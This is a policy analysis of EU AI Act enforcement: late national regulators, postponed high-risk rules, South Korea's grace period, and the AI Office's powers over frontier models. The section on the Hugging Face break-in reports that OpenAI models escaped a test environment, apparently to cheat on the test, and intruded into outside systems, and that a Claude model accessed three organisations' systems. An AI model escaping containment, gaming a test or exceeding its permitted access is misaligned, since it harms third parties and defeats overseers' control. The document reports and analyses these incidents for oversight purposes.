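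### Representatives and test environments

A non-EU company that sells a high-risk system in the EU must appoint an authorised representative in a member state of its choice. The representative keeps the technical documents and answers authorities' questions. The chosen country's regulator does not become the company's lead authority, and Germany, for example, can still act against a system on sale in Germany.

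Appointing a representative in a country without an authority gives a developer only a small advantage, but it could matter in a dispute. Suppose an American developer's only representative is in Belgium and refuses to give documents to the German authority. The German authority would normally ask its Belgian counterpart for help, but Belgium doesn't have one. Germany could still order the product off the German market, which most companies would want to avoid, so the arrangement is most useful to a developer with few sales to lose.

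Regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new AI under supervision, may be more attractive. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith can't be fined under the AI Act for breaches during the test. At the end it receives a report, which notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take into account in its favour. Other member states have to recognise its participation, so a generous authority in one country could make approval easier in all the others.

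A company may be able to apply to a sandbox in a country where it isn't headquartered, and it may have good reasons to do so. A hospital supplier will get more help from an authority that knows a lot about medical software, and a small country may have a shorter waiting list. Forum-shopping would be a problem if companies chose the authority that asked the fewest questions. The Act limits this by requiring the Commission to set common rules on admission, participation and exit. Authorities must also stop a test if it creates serious risks that the company can't reduce, and the company remains liable for any harm it causes to other people.

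## Postponing duties, grace periods and back-up regulators

Legislators who expect regulators not to be in place on time can postpone the duties, start them without fines, or give the regulator's job to someone else. The EU has used all three in the AI Act, and South Korea has begun applying its AI law without fines. Each option has drawbacks, and governments that are late in setting up regulators usually bear very little of the burden.

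| Option | Main cost | Who bears most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone the duty | Lost protection; money spent on preparing too early | People affected by the AI; companies that prepared on time |
| Start the duty but hold back fines | Weaker compliance | People affected; companies that comply while competitors wait |
| Name a default authority in the law | Extra work for a body that did not plan for it | That body's staff and the people who rely on its other work |
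| Let an existing body do the job temporarily | Less specialised checks and a later handover | People who rely on those checks |
| Supervise centrally until the country is ready | Staff in Brussels | The EU budget, including taxpayers in countries that were on time |
| Start the duty with no regulator | Uneven compliance and private lawsuits | Victims and law-abiding companies |

### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

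The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, by 16 months to 2 December 2027, and the rules for high-risk AI in products by a year to 2 August 2028.

Sources disagree about when lawmakers adopted it. Marcelin's timeline, updated in October, gives 29 May. But the Official Journal text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), dates Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June. The law was signed on 8 July. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

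That was six days before the rules for hiring tools were due to take effect. Observers had expected a deal in late April, but negotiators were still arguing about the products in Annex I, according to a legal article on Mondaq. Until July, a developer therefore had to either keep paying for preparations it might not need for another 16 months or stop and risk the postponement not passing in time.

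The main reason for the delay was probably the lack of technical standards. The Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, for example, but it doesn't specify how accurate a program that ranks job applicants must be or how to measure this. Harmonised standards should supply such details. If a system conforms to one listed in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that the system meets the requirements of the Act which that standard covers.

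The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development, Marcelin reports.

The European Parliament and Council of the EU gave delays in setting up national authorities as another reason for postponing the high-risk rules. But most developers of hiring tools assess their own products, so they can comply without contacting an authority. Even though the same authorities were missing, lawmakers let the transparency rules and the ban on nudification apps start in 2026, apart from a four-month extension for marking the output of existing generators. The delays alone would therefore probably not have led lawmakers to postpone the high-risk rules.

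For AI in products, the two delays make each other worse. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. Under the amended Act, manufacturers of products containing high-risk AI keep this option only if they also follow standards or substitute Commission specifications that cover all the high-risk requirements. Otherwise they need a notified body, which normally needs approval from a notifying authority. Late standards therefore leave more manufacturers needing notified bodies, while governments that are late in appointing notifying authorities delay the approval of those bodies.

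### A fixed date or a test of readiness

The Commission's original proposal, in November 2025, tied the start of the high-risk rules to its confirmation that standards or other adequate support were available. The rules for uses such as hiring would have begun six months after that confirmation, and no later than December 2027. Those for products would have begun twelve months after it, and no later than August 2028.

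Parliament and the Council turned these into fixed dates and told the Commission to have the supporting material ready in time. Fixed dates are easier for companies, which can plan for a date more than a year away but might struggle to react to a Commission decision within six months.

The Commission's test did not depend on whether countries had named their authorities. Adding that condition would have let one late government delay the rules in all 27 countries. Separate dates for each country would avoid this, but then a government could keep the rules from applying to its local employers by not appointing an authority.

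Fixed dates have a weakness too, because the preparations can still run late. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how developers should monitor high-risk systems after selling them. That is only three months before the first high-risk rules begin. If the standards are also late, companies will have a strong case for another postponement.

### Who wanted the delay and who loses from it

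In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the EU for a two-year pause. The best argument for a delay is that companies should not have to meet requirements whose meaning is still unsettled. This is convincing for accuracy tests, but much less so for simpler duties such as keeping records of what a system does.

The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, were worried about the postponement. In a joint opinion in January 2026, they asked lawmakers to keep the delay as short as possible and to consider leaving the original dates in place for some duties, such as transparency.

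The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, by contrast, thinks the high-risk rules demand too much and that a delay doesn't change that. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has only given itself more time.

Job applicants, students and borrowers lose the most from the delay. Discrimination law and the GDPR still protect them, but for another 16 months the AI Act does not require developers to check their systems for bias or document how those systems work.

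Some of that protection will be lost for longer, because the Act exempts systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 will be exempt but the same tool launched in January 2028 will not, which gives developers a reason to launch early. The exemption may not last long for software that changes every few months, but a bank could keep using an old credit-scoring program for years.

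The postponement also helped governments that had missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing authorities. The deadline stayed in place, but those authorities would now have much less to do from August 2026, which removed some of the pressure to appoint them. Lawmakers could have asked for something in return, such as a binding timetable from each late country, but they did not.

They also permanently weakened one duty. Since February 2025, companies had had to ensure that their staff knew enough about the AI they used. Now companies only have to take measures to support that knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level. The lack of a regulator matters less for this duty now, but only because the duty requires so little.

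### South Korea's year without fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users in advance about generative AI and about "high-impact" AI, which includes loan screening. They must also label AI-made output that people could mistake for reality. Companies that fail to do so can be fined up to 30 million won, or about $20,400, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI*.

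South Korea already had a regulator, its science ministry. In November 2025, the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* announced that there would be no fines for at least a year and that companies would get help with their duties during that time. The ministry is also investigating only in exceptional cases, according to the US government's International Trade Administration.

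Korea's grace period is looser than the one the EU gave to developers of general-purpose models. The EU's lawmakers wrote an end date into the AI Act, whereas the Korean ministry promised "at least" a year and can extend the period. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". A company could safely assume it would not be fined in 2026, and might hope for the same in 2027.

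Few small companies were ready at the start. In a survey presented at the National Assembly in January, only 2% of 101 startups said they had a plan and were preparing, the Korean newspaper ETNews reported.

Many companies have since asked the ministry for help. By late September its support desk had received 461 online enquiries, including 212 about the transparency duties and 117 about whether a system counts as high-impact, according to 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. One complaint is that a company may mark AI output invisibly only if it also tells users in words or speech, which removes much of the benefit of an invisible mark. A bill in the National Assembly would divide the labelling duty between companies that develop models and those that use them.

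The one-year grace period ends in January 2027. In early December, the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked the government to extend it because the criteria were still unclear. The government had not announced a decision by then.

The employers have a point about high-impact AI. The government is revising its guidance on which systems qualify and hopes to finish in January, but the work could last until mid-2027, according to *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026) in the daily 서울신문. Fines could therefore begin before the guidance is ready. The ministry could extend the grace period for high-impact AI alone and start fining companies that don't label deepfakes, a duty that is usually much clearer.

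A grace period is most useful if somebody uses it to work out what the rules mean. South Korea has a ministry and a support desk for this, and a year may still be too short. In a country with no authority, companies would have nobody to send those 461 questions to, and they could be as confused at the end of the grace period as they were at the start.

### A default authority in the law itself

The AI Act could name an authority that automatically takes over when a government fails to choose one. The 2026 amendments do this for the approval of some testers. Each country already has authorities that approve testers for products such as medical devices. If the law on such a product lets testers apply for product and AI approval together, the same authority now handles both, unless the government picks another for the AI approval. A Belgian tester of medical devices would then no longer have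 to wait for Belgium's AI bill.

The original Act had a similar rule for market surveillance. Under Article 74, the authorities that check products such as toys and lifts also supervise high-risk AI in them unless the government decides otherwise, and financial supervisors are responsible for banks' high-risk AI. But the Act has no default authority for the bans, hiring tools or exam software.

Lawmakers could have chosen data protection authorities for these areas. Every country has one, and the GDPR guarantees its independence. The EU's regulation on political advertising is a precedent, as it makes data protection authorities responsible for its rules on targeting adverts with personal data.

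The main objection is that these authorities already lack staff and money. Making one the default regulator without giving it a budget could create a regulator that can do little in practice. The AI Act would also have to give the authority its own power to fine, as the GDPR does, but even that power was of little help in Slovenia before the country passed a national law.

Still, a default authority with too few staff is better than none, because it can at least receive complaints and order the worst systems off the market. Having a default might also speed governments up, since a ministry that wants its telecoms regulator to supervise AI would have a reason to get its law passed before the data protection authority settled into the role.

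### Temporary and central supervision

The EU also temporarily allows notified bodies that assess products under older laws to assess the high-risk AI in those products without a designation under the AI Act. An authority must already have checked the bodies' independence and competence, and they must apply for designation within 18 months, by late January 2028.

It is unclear what happens after that. The article sets only a deadline for applying, but the European Parliament and Council of the EU explain in a recital that the power lasts 18 months. On that reading, the power ends six months before the rules for AI in products begin, so manufacturers could face a shortage of testers when they need them most. The arrangement also has a drawback for patients, since a firm with expertise in infusion pumps may know very little about machine learning.

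Governments can also use existing bodies temporarily. Ireland let a minister coordinate its 15 regulators until its new AI office was ready, whereas Poland chose to build a new commission first. If Poland had let its telecoms regulator fill in, people there might already have had somewhere to complain.

Central supervision is the most ambitious alternative, and the United States uses it for health insurance. States normally enforce the national rules that the Affordable Care Act of 2010 set for insurers. If a state lacks the legal authority to enforce them, or does not do so, a federal agency, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, enforces them instead. Texas, Oklahoma and Wyoming are among the states that have left this work to the agency. Their residents have a regulator, but the federal government pays for it, and the states have little reason to take over.

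In the EU, the AI Office could enforce the bans in Belgium until Belgium had its own authority. The Omnibus did give the office new responsibilities, but they are permanent and apply in every country. To avoid the American problem, the EU could charge late governments for the work. A monthly bill would put much more pressure on a finance ministry than a court fine that might arrive in 2031. But the governments most likely to be late would vote on this rule and would probably oppose it.

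### Should duties start without a regulator?

Some duties may be worth starting on time even if nobody can enforce them yet. They give companies a date to prepare for, and they strengthen customers' position. For example, a hospital that buys software can make the supplier promise to comply with all applicable law, and claim damages if the supplier does not. If a duty is postponed, such a promise covers it only if the contract specifically mentions it.

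The evidence for this is mixed. Websites cut back on outside vendors when the GDPR began, without waiting for fines, but the cutbacks lasted only a few months. In South Korea, hardly any of the startups surveyed were preparing when the law took effect. But they knew fines were at least a year away, and larger companies with legal departments may have done much more.

An early start probably works best for duties that are easy to understand and check. An employer that buys call-centre software can ask whether it reads workers' emotions, and needs no technical standard to understand the answer. The same employer would find it much harder to judge a 200-page risk assessment, so requiring one early might mainly produce paperwork and contract disputes. Lawmakers were therefore right to keep the bans and transparency rules while postponing most of the high-risk rules, even if 16 months was longer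 than some of the duties needed.

Researchers could use the postponement to test the argument by comparing contracts for hiring tools from before November 2025, when the Commission proposed the delay, with contracts from after July 2026. If legal dates drive preparation, promises about risk management and documentation should have become rarer or moved to later dates. If the contracts barely changed, companies were probably responding to something else, such as their customers' worries about bias.

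Researchers could also compare developers that sell mainly in Italy, which named its authorities early, with developers that sell mainly in Belgium. If both groups prepared equally hard before the delay, that would support starting duties without a regulator. If only those selling mainly in Italy prepared, that would suggest that companies wait until somebody can enforce the rules, although differences between the two markets could also contribute.

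The nudification ban could be tested sooner. Researchers could compare how many of these apps people can reach from Belgium, Austria and Croatia with how many they can reach from Germany and Italy. The first weeks after 2 December would be the most informative, because a German order could later remove an app from the Belgian market too. In South Korea, researchers could check how many AI-made images carry labels before and after fines begin. A sudden rise once fines begin would suggest that the duty had done little on its own, unless new guidance came out at the same time.

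## What the gaps mean for the oversight of frontier models

The rules for the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini still apply despite the missing authorities in Belgium and Austria. Under Article 88 of the AI Act, only the Commission can enforce the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models, and it must give this work to the AI Office.

The EU's duties for developers of frontier models began on 2 August 2025, but until 2 August 2026 the AI Office in Brussels could not fine developers, test their models without their agreement or compel them to hand over documents. Less than two weeks before those powers took effect, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into another company's systems.

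### A year of duties without powers

From August 2025, every developer of a new general-purpose model had to keep technical documentation, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the model's training data. Developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, also had to assess and reduce serious risks from their models, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

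The AI Office spent the year mostly in informal contact with developers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, describes the office's approach before August 2026 as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies could sign a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to comply, or meet the same duties another way.

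The Commission also planned for an independent panel of scientists to send it "qualified alerts" about dangerous models, and the AI Office would follow up on the alerts with the few tools it had, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). But the Commission did not appoint the panel's 60 members until 1 June 2026, so no panel was in place to send alerts for ten of the twelve months (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, European Commission, 2026).

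Some evidence shows how developers behaved in the meantime. In late August 2026, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission chose companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions. Euractiv had earlier found that many developers published very little or nothing about their data.

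Filling in a form about training data is one of the easier duties, and anyone can check whether a company has done it. If dozens of companies neglected it or ignored the regulator's questions, compliance with the less visible duties may well have been worse. But the Commission has not published how many companies complied, and some of the 30 companies may have only older models, which don't have to meet the rules until August 2027.

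The Commission probably can't fine a model developer for a breach that ended before August 2026. The Act delayed Article 101, which creates these fines, until then, and EU law generally forbids retroactive penalties. Developers are therefore in a stronger position than companies that used a banned system in a country that already had penalty rules.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the procedural rules for cases about AI models, gives the European Commission five years to impose a fine. The period starts on the day of the breach or, if the breach continues, on the day it ends. The regulation has no rule on conduct before August 2026. The time limit only determines how late the Commission can impose a fine, so it doesn't create a penalty for earlier conduct, even though five years reach back well before that date.

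Breaches that continued past 2 August 2026 are different, because the Commission can fine a developer for the months since then. For example, it can fine a developer that released a model in October 2025 and still has not published a summary of its training data. A developer that released a model at the same time but published the summary in June 2026 has probably escaped a fine altogether.

### From a request for documents to a recall

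The AI Office will usually begin with a request for information. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company then risks a fine for not replying (Euractiv). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, points out that refusing a request is punishable in itself, so the Commission does not have to prove that the model was unsafe.

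If the documents are not enough to judge whether a company complies, the AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also evaluate a frontier model to investigate a serious risk, for example after an alert from the scientific panel. The company must provide the necessary access, which can include the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the servers that run it. The Commission can ask for as much access as the company's own employees have.

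It can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the testers do. This is sensible, because a developer that saw the test questions could train its model to pass them. But without the logs, the developer would find it harder to notice if someone misused the testers' access to steal the model, so the experts have to commit to security rules of their own.

If the evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. Before doing so, it can hold a structured dialogue in which the company may offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Most cases will probably end at this stage because a company would usually rather change its safeguards than lose access to the EU market.

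As a last resort, the Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier raised this possibility on 11 September when asked about OpenAI's incidents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of a breach.

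A withdrawal would hurt a company commercially, but it would apply only to the EU market, so an American developer could still run the same model in its own test environment in California. It would also do little about a model whose weights anyone can download, because people would keep the copies they already have.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with €20 billion in turnover could owe up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages. The company's outside lawyers and experts can then see nearly all the evidence, under confidentiality rules.

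The procedural rules took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers began (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026), and that delay was too short to matter.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the first requests

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped their closed environment during a test of their abilities and reached the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) writes that the models were trying to cheat on the test and calls the incident the first documented case of its kind. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act.

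Anthropic began disclosing similar incidents on 30 July. During tests, a Claude model had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Most of the requests seem to have concerned copyright, but some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about security. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how these companies prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give to outside evaluators and how they monitor the use of a model after its release. Some developers received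 no request because they had been in close contact with the Commission for months.

By mid-October the AI Office had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins. Both had volunteered documents, but the office considered them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition, demanded documents about safety incidents from both companies on 14 October.

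In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, Uuk writes.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Even if it opens proceedings, it can close them without a fine.

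The AI Office has moved quickly so far. It was close to a formal case about four months after gaining its powers, whereas data protection authorities took more than a year to open an inquiry into Google's location tracking. But sending letters is easier than reaching a decision. The Commission's Grok investigation under the Digital Services Act still had no decision after more than ten months.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

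The AI Act applies to companies "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union" (Article 2, reprinted in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It exempts research, testing and development before a model's release. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that legal experts dispute the Commission's power to investigate incidents during testing.

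Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks its drafters never considered agents that escape during a test. An unnamed Commission official replied, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but argued that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports both statements and adds that the Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU.

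The official's argument makes sense as policy but is hard to find in the text. A company places a model on the market when it supplies the model to others as part of its business. A model that breaks into someone's servers can cause harm in the EU without having been supplied to anyone.

Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument. It requires developers of frontier models to assess and reduce serious risks from a model's development as well as its release and use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc). On this reading, a company that sells a frontier model in the EU must also have managed the risks of building and testing it.

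OpenAI could argue that the duty covers only its released models, and that the models in the test were different. That argument depends largely on which versions escaped. Euronews reported that the incidents happened before the models were on the EU market, but Stan describes one of the models as Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling that version in the EU, the exemption for tests before release would not cover it. Cornelißen reports that the Commission has declined to say which model versions are available in the EU.

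If Scannell is right, no duty under the Act applied to the tests, so this is not an enforcement vacuum. Giving the AI Office more staff would not help because lawmakers would have to change the Act itself. They would have a good reason to, since a company can use a powerful model internally for months before anyone outside can buy it.

Timing is a separate problem for the Commission. The Hugging Face break-in and at least some of Anthropic's incidents ended before the Commission had the power to fine anyone. Even if the Act covers such tests, the Commission probably can't fine OpenAI for the July break-in itself. It could fine the company if its precautions were still inadequate after 2 August, or if it gave misleading answers. The November questions about what the companies have changed since the incidents would help to build such a case.

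### About 40 people for the frontier

In July, Stan put the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people. A month earlier, Virkkunen had told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The two figures may be different counts of the same unit. By either count, roughly 40 people supervise the safety of the most capable models for the whole EU, slightly fewer than the Bundesnetzagentur plans to have for AI systems in Germany alone.

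The comparison is less bad for the AI Office than it looks, because few companies build frontier models. If there were a dozen, the unit would have three or four people for each. That is enough to read a company's risk assessment carefully and ask good questions, but probably not to test every major new model independently while also running formal proceedings against two of the largest developers. Other staff at the office must handle the replies on copyright and the AI systems that lawmakers handed over in 2026.

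Virkkunen defends the unit by saying that most of its staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission. Anthropic has offered ENISA access to Mythos, a model whose cyberattack abilities prompted the parliamentary question. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

The office can also bring in outside experts. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly, without a call for applications. When it checks an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer or another developer over at least the previous 12 months. The rule is reasonable, but the people who know most about testing frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them, so the office may have few experts to choose from.

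In November, three non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders in an open letter to enforce the frontier rules fully. They want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify details such as how much computing power a company used and how its models performed in tests (Uuk).

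The Commission can fine a company for giving false information, but only if it finds out that the information is false. A developer that overlooks a break-in, or decides that it was too minor to report, will not mention it in its reply. At a special meeting on 9 October, the scientific panel discussed models that had escaped their developers' control, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Euronews wrote that the panel's members were concerned that many incidents may go unreported.

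The AI Office has opened channels that could reveal some problems with frontier models. Employees can use a whistleblower tool, and companies that build products on someone else's model can report problems with it. The office could learn more from a few well-placed tips than from many pages of company documents, but employees will use the tool only if they trust the office to protect them.

Regnier also said in September that the AI Act was "fully enforced". This was roughly true of the duties of model developers, as the AI Office had started to use its powers. It was wrong for the bans and the transparency rules, because several member states had no authority to enforce them.

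### What the 2026 amendments moved to Brussels

The original Act already let the AI Office supervise AI systems built by a model's own developer. The 2026 amendments made this responsibility exclusive and extended it to companies in the same group and to systems within very large online platforms and search engines.

Besides the exceptions for police, border authorities and banks, the European Commission's *Article 75* page lists exceptions for AI in products covered by EU safety laws, AI for critical infrastructure, and AI for the courts. If Google sold a power-grid control system based on its own Gemini model, a national authority would supervise the system and the AI Office would supervise the model.

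The transfer of oversight to the AI Office reduces the damage that governments can do by appointing regulators late. Many AI users in Belgium and Austria use a chatbot from one of a few large developers, and the Office can now act against those developers for breaches anywhere in the EU. The transfer also avoids having 27 national authorities question the same company about the same chatbot.

The new ban on non-consensual sexual images shows how technical this work can be. It applies even to a general chatbot not designed for such images, if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them without much technical effort and the developer lacks adequate safeguards (the European Parliament and Council of the EU). In a case over Grok, the AI Office would therefore have to test how well xAI's safeguards work and decide whether they are adequate. Finding a handful of illegal images would probably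 not be enough.

The AI Office also gained duties that will begin when the high-risk rules apply. Providers of the high-risk systems it supervises will have to report serious incidents to it instead of to a national authority. It will also be responsible for assessing the few systems that need an independent check before sale, but it must delegate the tests to notified bodies, which the developer pays.

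The Act made the AI Office responsible for many AI systems in July, but the rules for running cases about AI systems were still a draft in late November. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* broadly supports the draft, including its safeguards on access to the file and its time limits for bringing cases. The institute wants better protection for outsiders who give the Commission information, and equal treatment of the parties on procedural deadlines.

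Until the Commission adopts these detailed rules, it can still ask questions and collect evidence, and the Act guarantees a company the right to see the evidence against it. But the AI Office would risk a court challenge to its procedure if it tried to finish a case under the new ban before the rules exist. So the AI Office too started supervising these systems without all the rules it needed, though for months rather than years.

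### Where the AI Office still needs national authorities

The AI Office can act against the developer of a chatbot but usually not against the businesses that use it. Its exclusive responsibility covers those businesses only if they are also the chatbot's provider or belong to the provider's group. If an employer in Vienna uploads recordings of video calls to a chatbot and asks which workers seem bored, the AI Office can examine whether the chatbot's developer broke the Act. Only an Austrian authority could stop the employer, and Austria has no such authority.

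| Breach | Who enforces the Act | Effect of having no national authority |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier developer fails to assess its model's risks | AI Office | None |
| A developer's own chatbot produces banned sexual images | AI Office | Small: the office may lack local help with an inspection |
| An employer uses that chatbot to read workers' emotions | National authority | Nobody can stop the employer under the Act |
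| A small firm sells a nudification app built on another company's model | National authorities | Only authorities in other countries can act against the firm |
| A small firm's hiring tool breaks the high-risk rules, from December 2027 | National authority | The same, and nobody local can ask the AI Office for information about the model |

The last two rows matter for frontier oversight because thousands of companies build products on a few models. Suppose a Belgian firm sells an exam-scoring program built on an American developer's model. In 2028, the developer updates the model, and the program then starts marking down pupils who write in a regional dialect. The firm may not know why, and the developer may refuse to explain what it changed.

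A national authority that can't get such information from the developer can turn to the AI Office, which must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. The authority can also ask the Commission to use its powers over the model. Belgium would have nobody to make either request. The Belgian firm could still complain about the developer directly to the AI Office, but it would have to report a flaw in its own product.

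The AI Office may also take longer to notice problems with a model if some countries have no authority. Companies will have to report serious incidents with most high-risk systems to national authorities. If schools in five countries have the same problem after the same update, five reports would quickly suggest that the model is the cause. But in a country without an authority, nobody would receive the report.

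Complaints have the same weakness. People have been able to use the AI Office's complaint tool since August, but a complaint about a small firm's app is a matter for a national authority. If someone in Antwerp reports a nudification app to the AI Office, the report may help the office learn which models such apps use. The office could then ask the model's developer why its safeguards failed, which might cut off several apps at once, but it could not order the app off the Belgian market.

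A national authority that asks the AI Office to investigate a system the office supervises must name the company, describe the facts and give good reasons for suspecting a breach. The office must take "utmost account" of the request and, if it opens a case, keep the country's contact point informed. A complaint from a private person carries much less weight.

The AI Office also depends on national authorities when it works in their countries. The market surveillance authority helps with inspections and must assist if an investigation requires access to a public authority's data or AI system. Suppose an Austrian ministry uses a frontier developer's chatbot to answer questions about benefits, and the AI Office suspects that the system breaks the Act. Article 75 provides no substitute for the missing Austrian authority. The office could ask the ministry to cooperate voluntarily or try to get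 the same information from the developer, but if both refused, it would be unclear how the office could lawfully examine the ministry's system.
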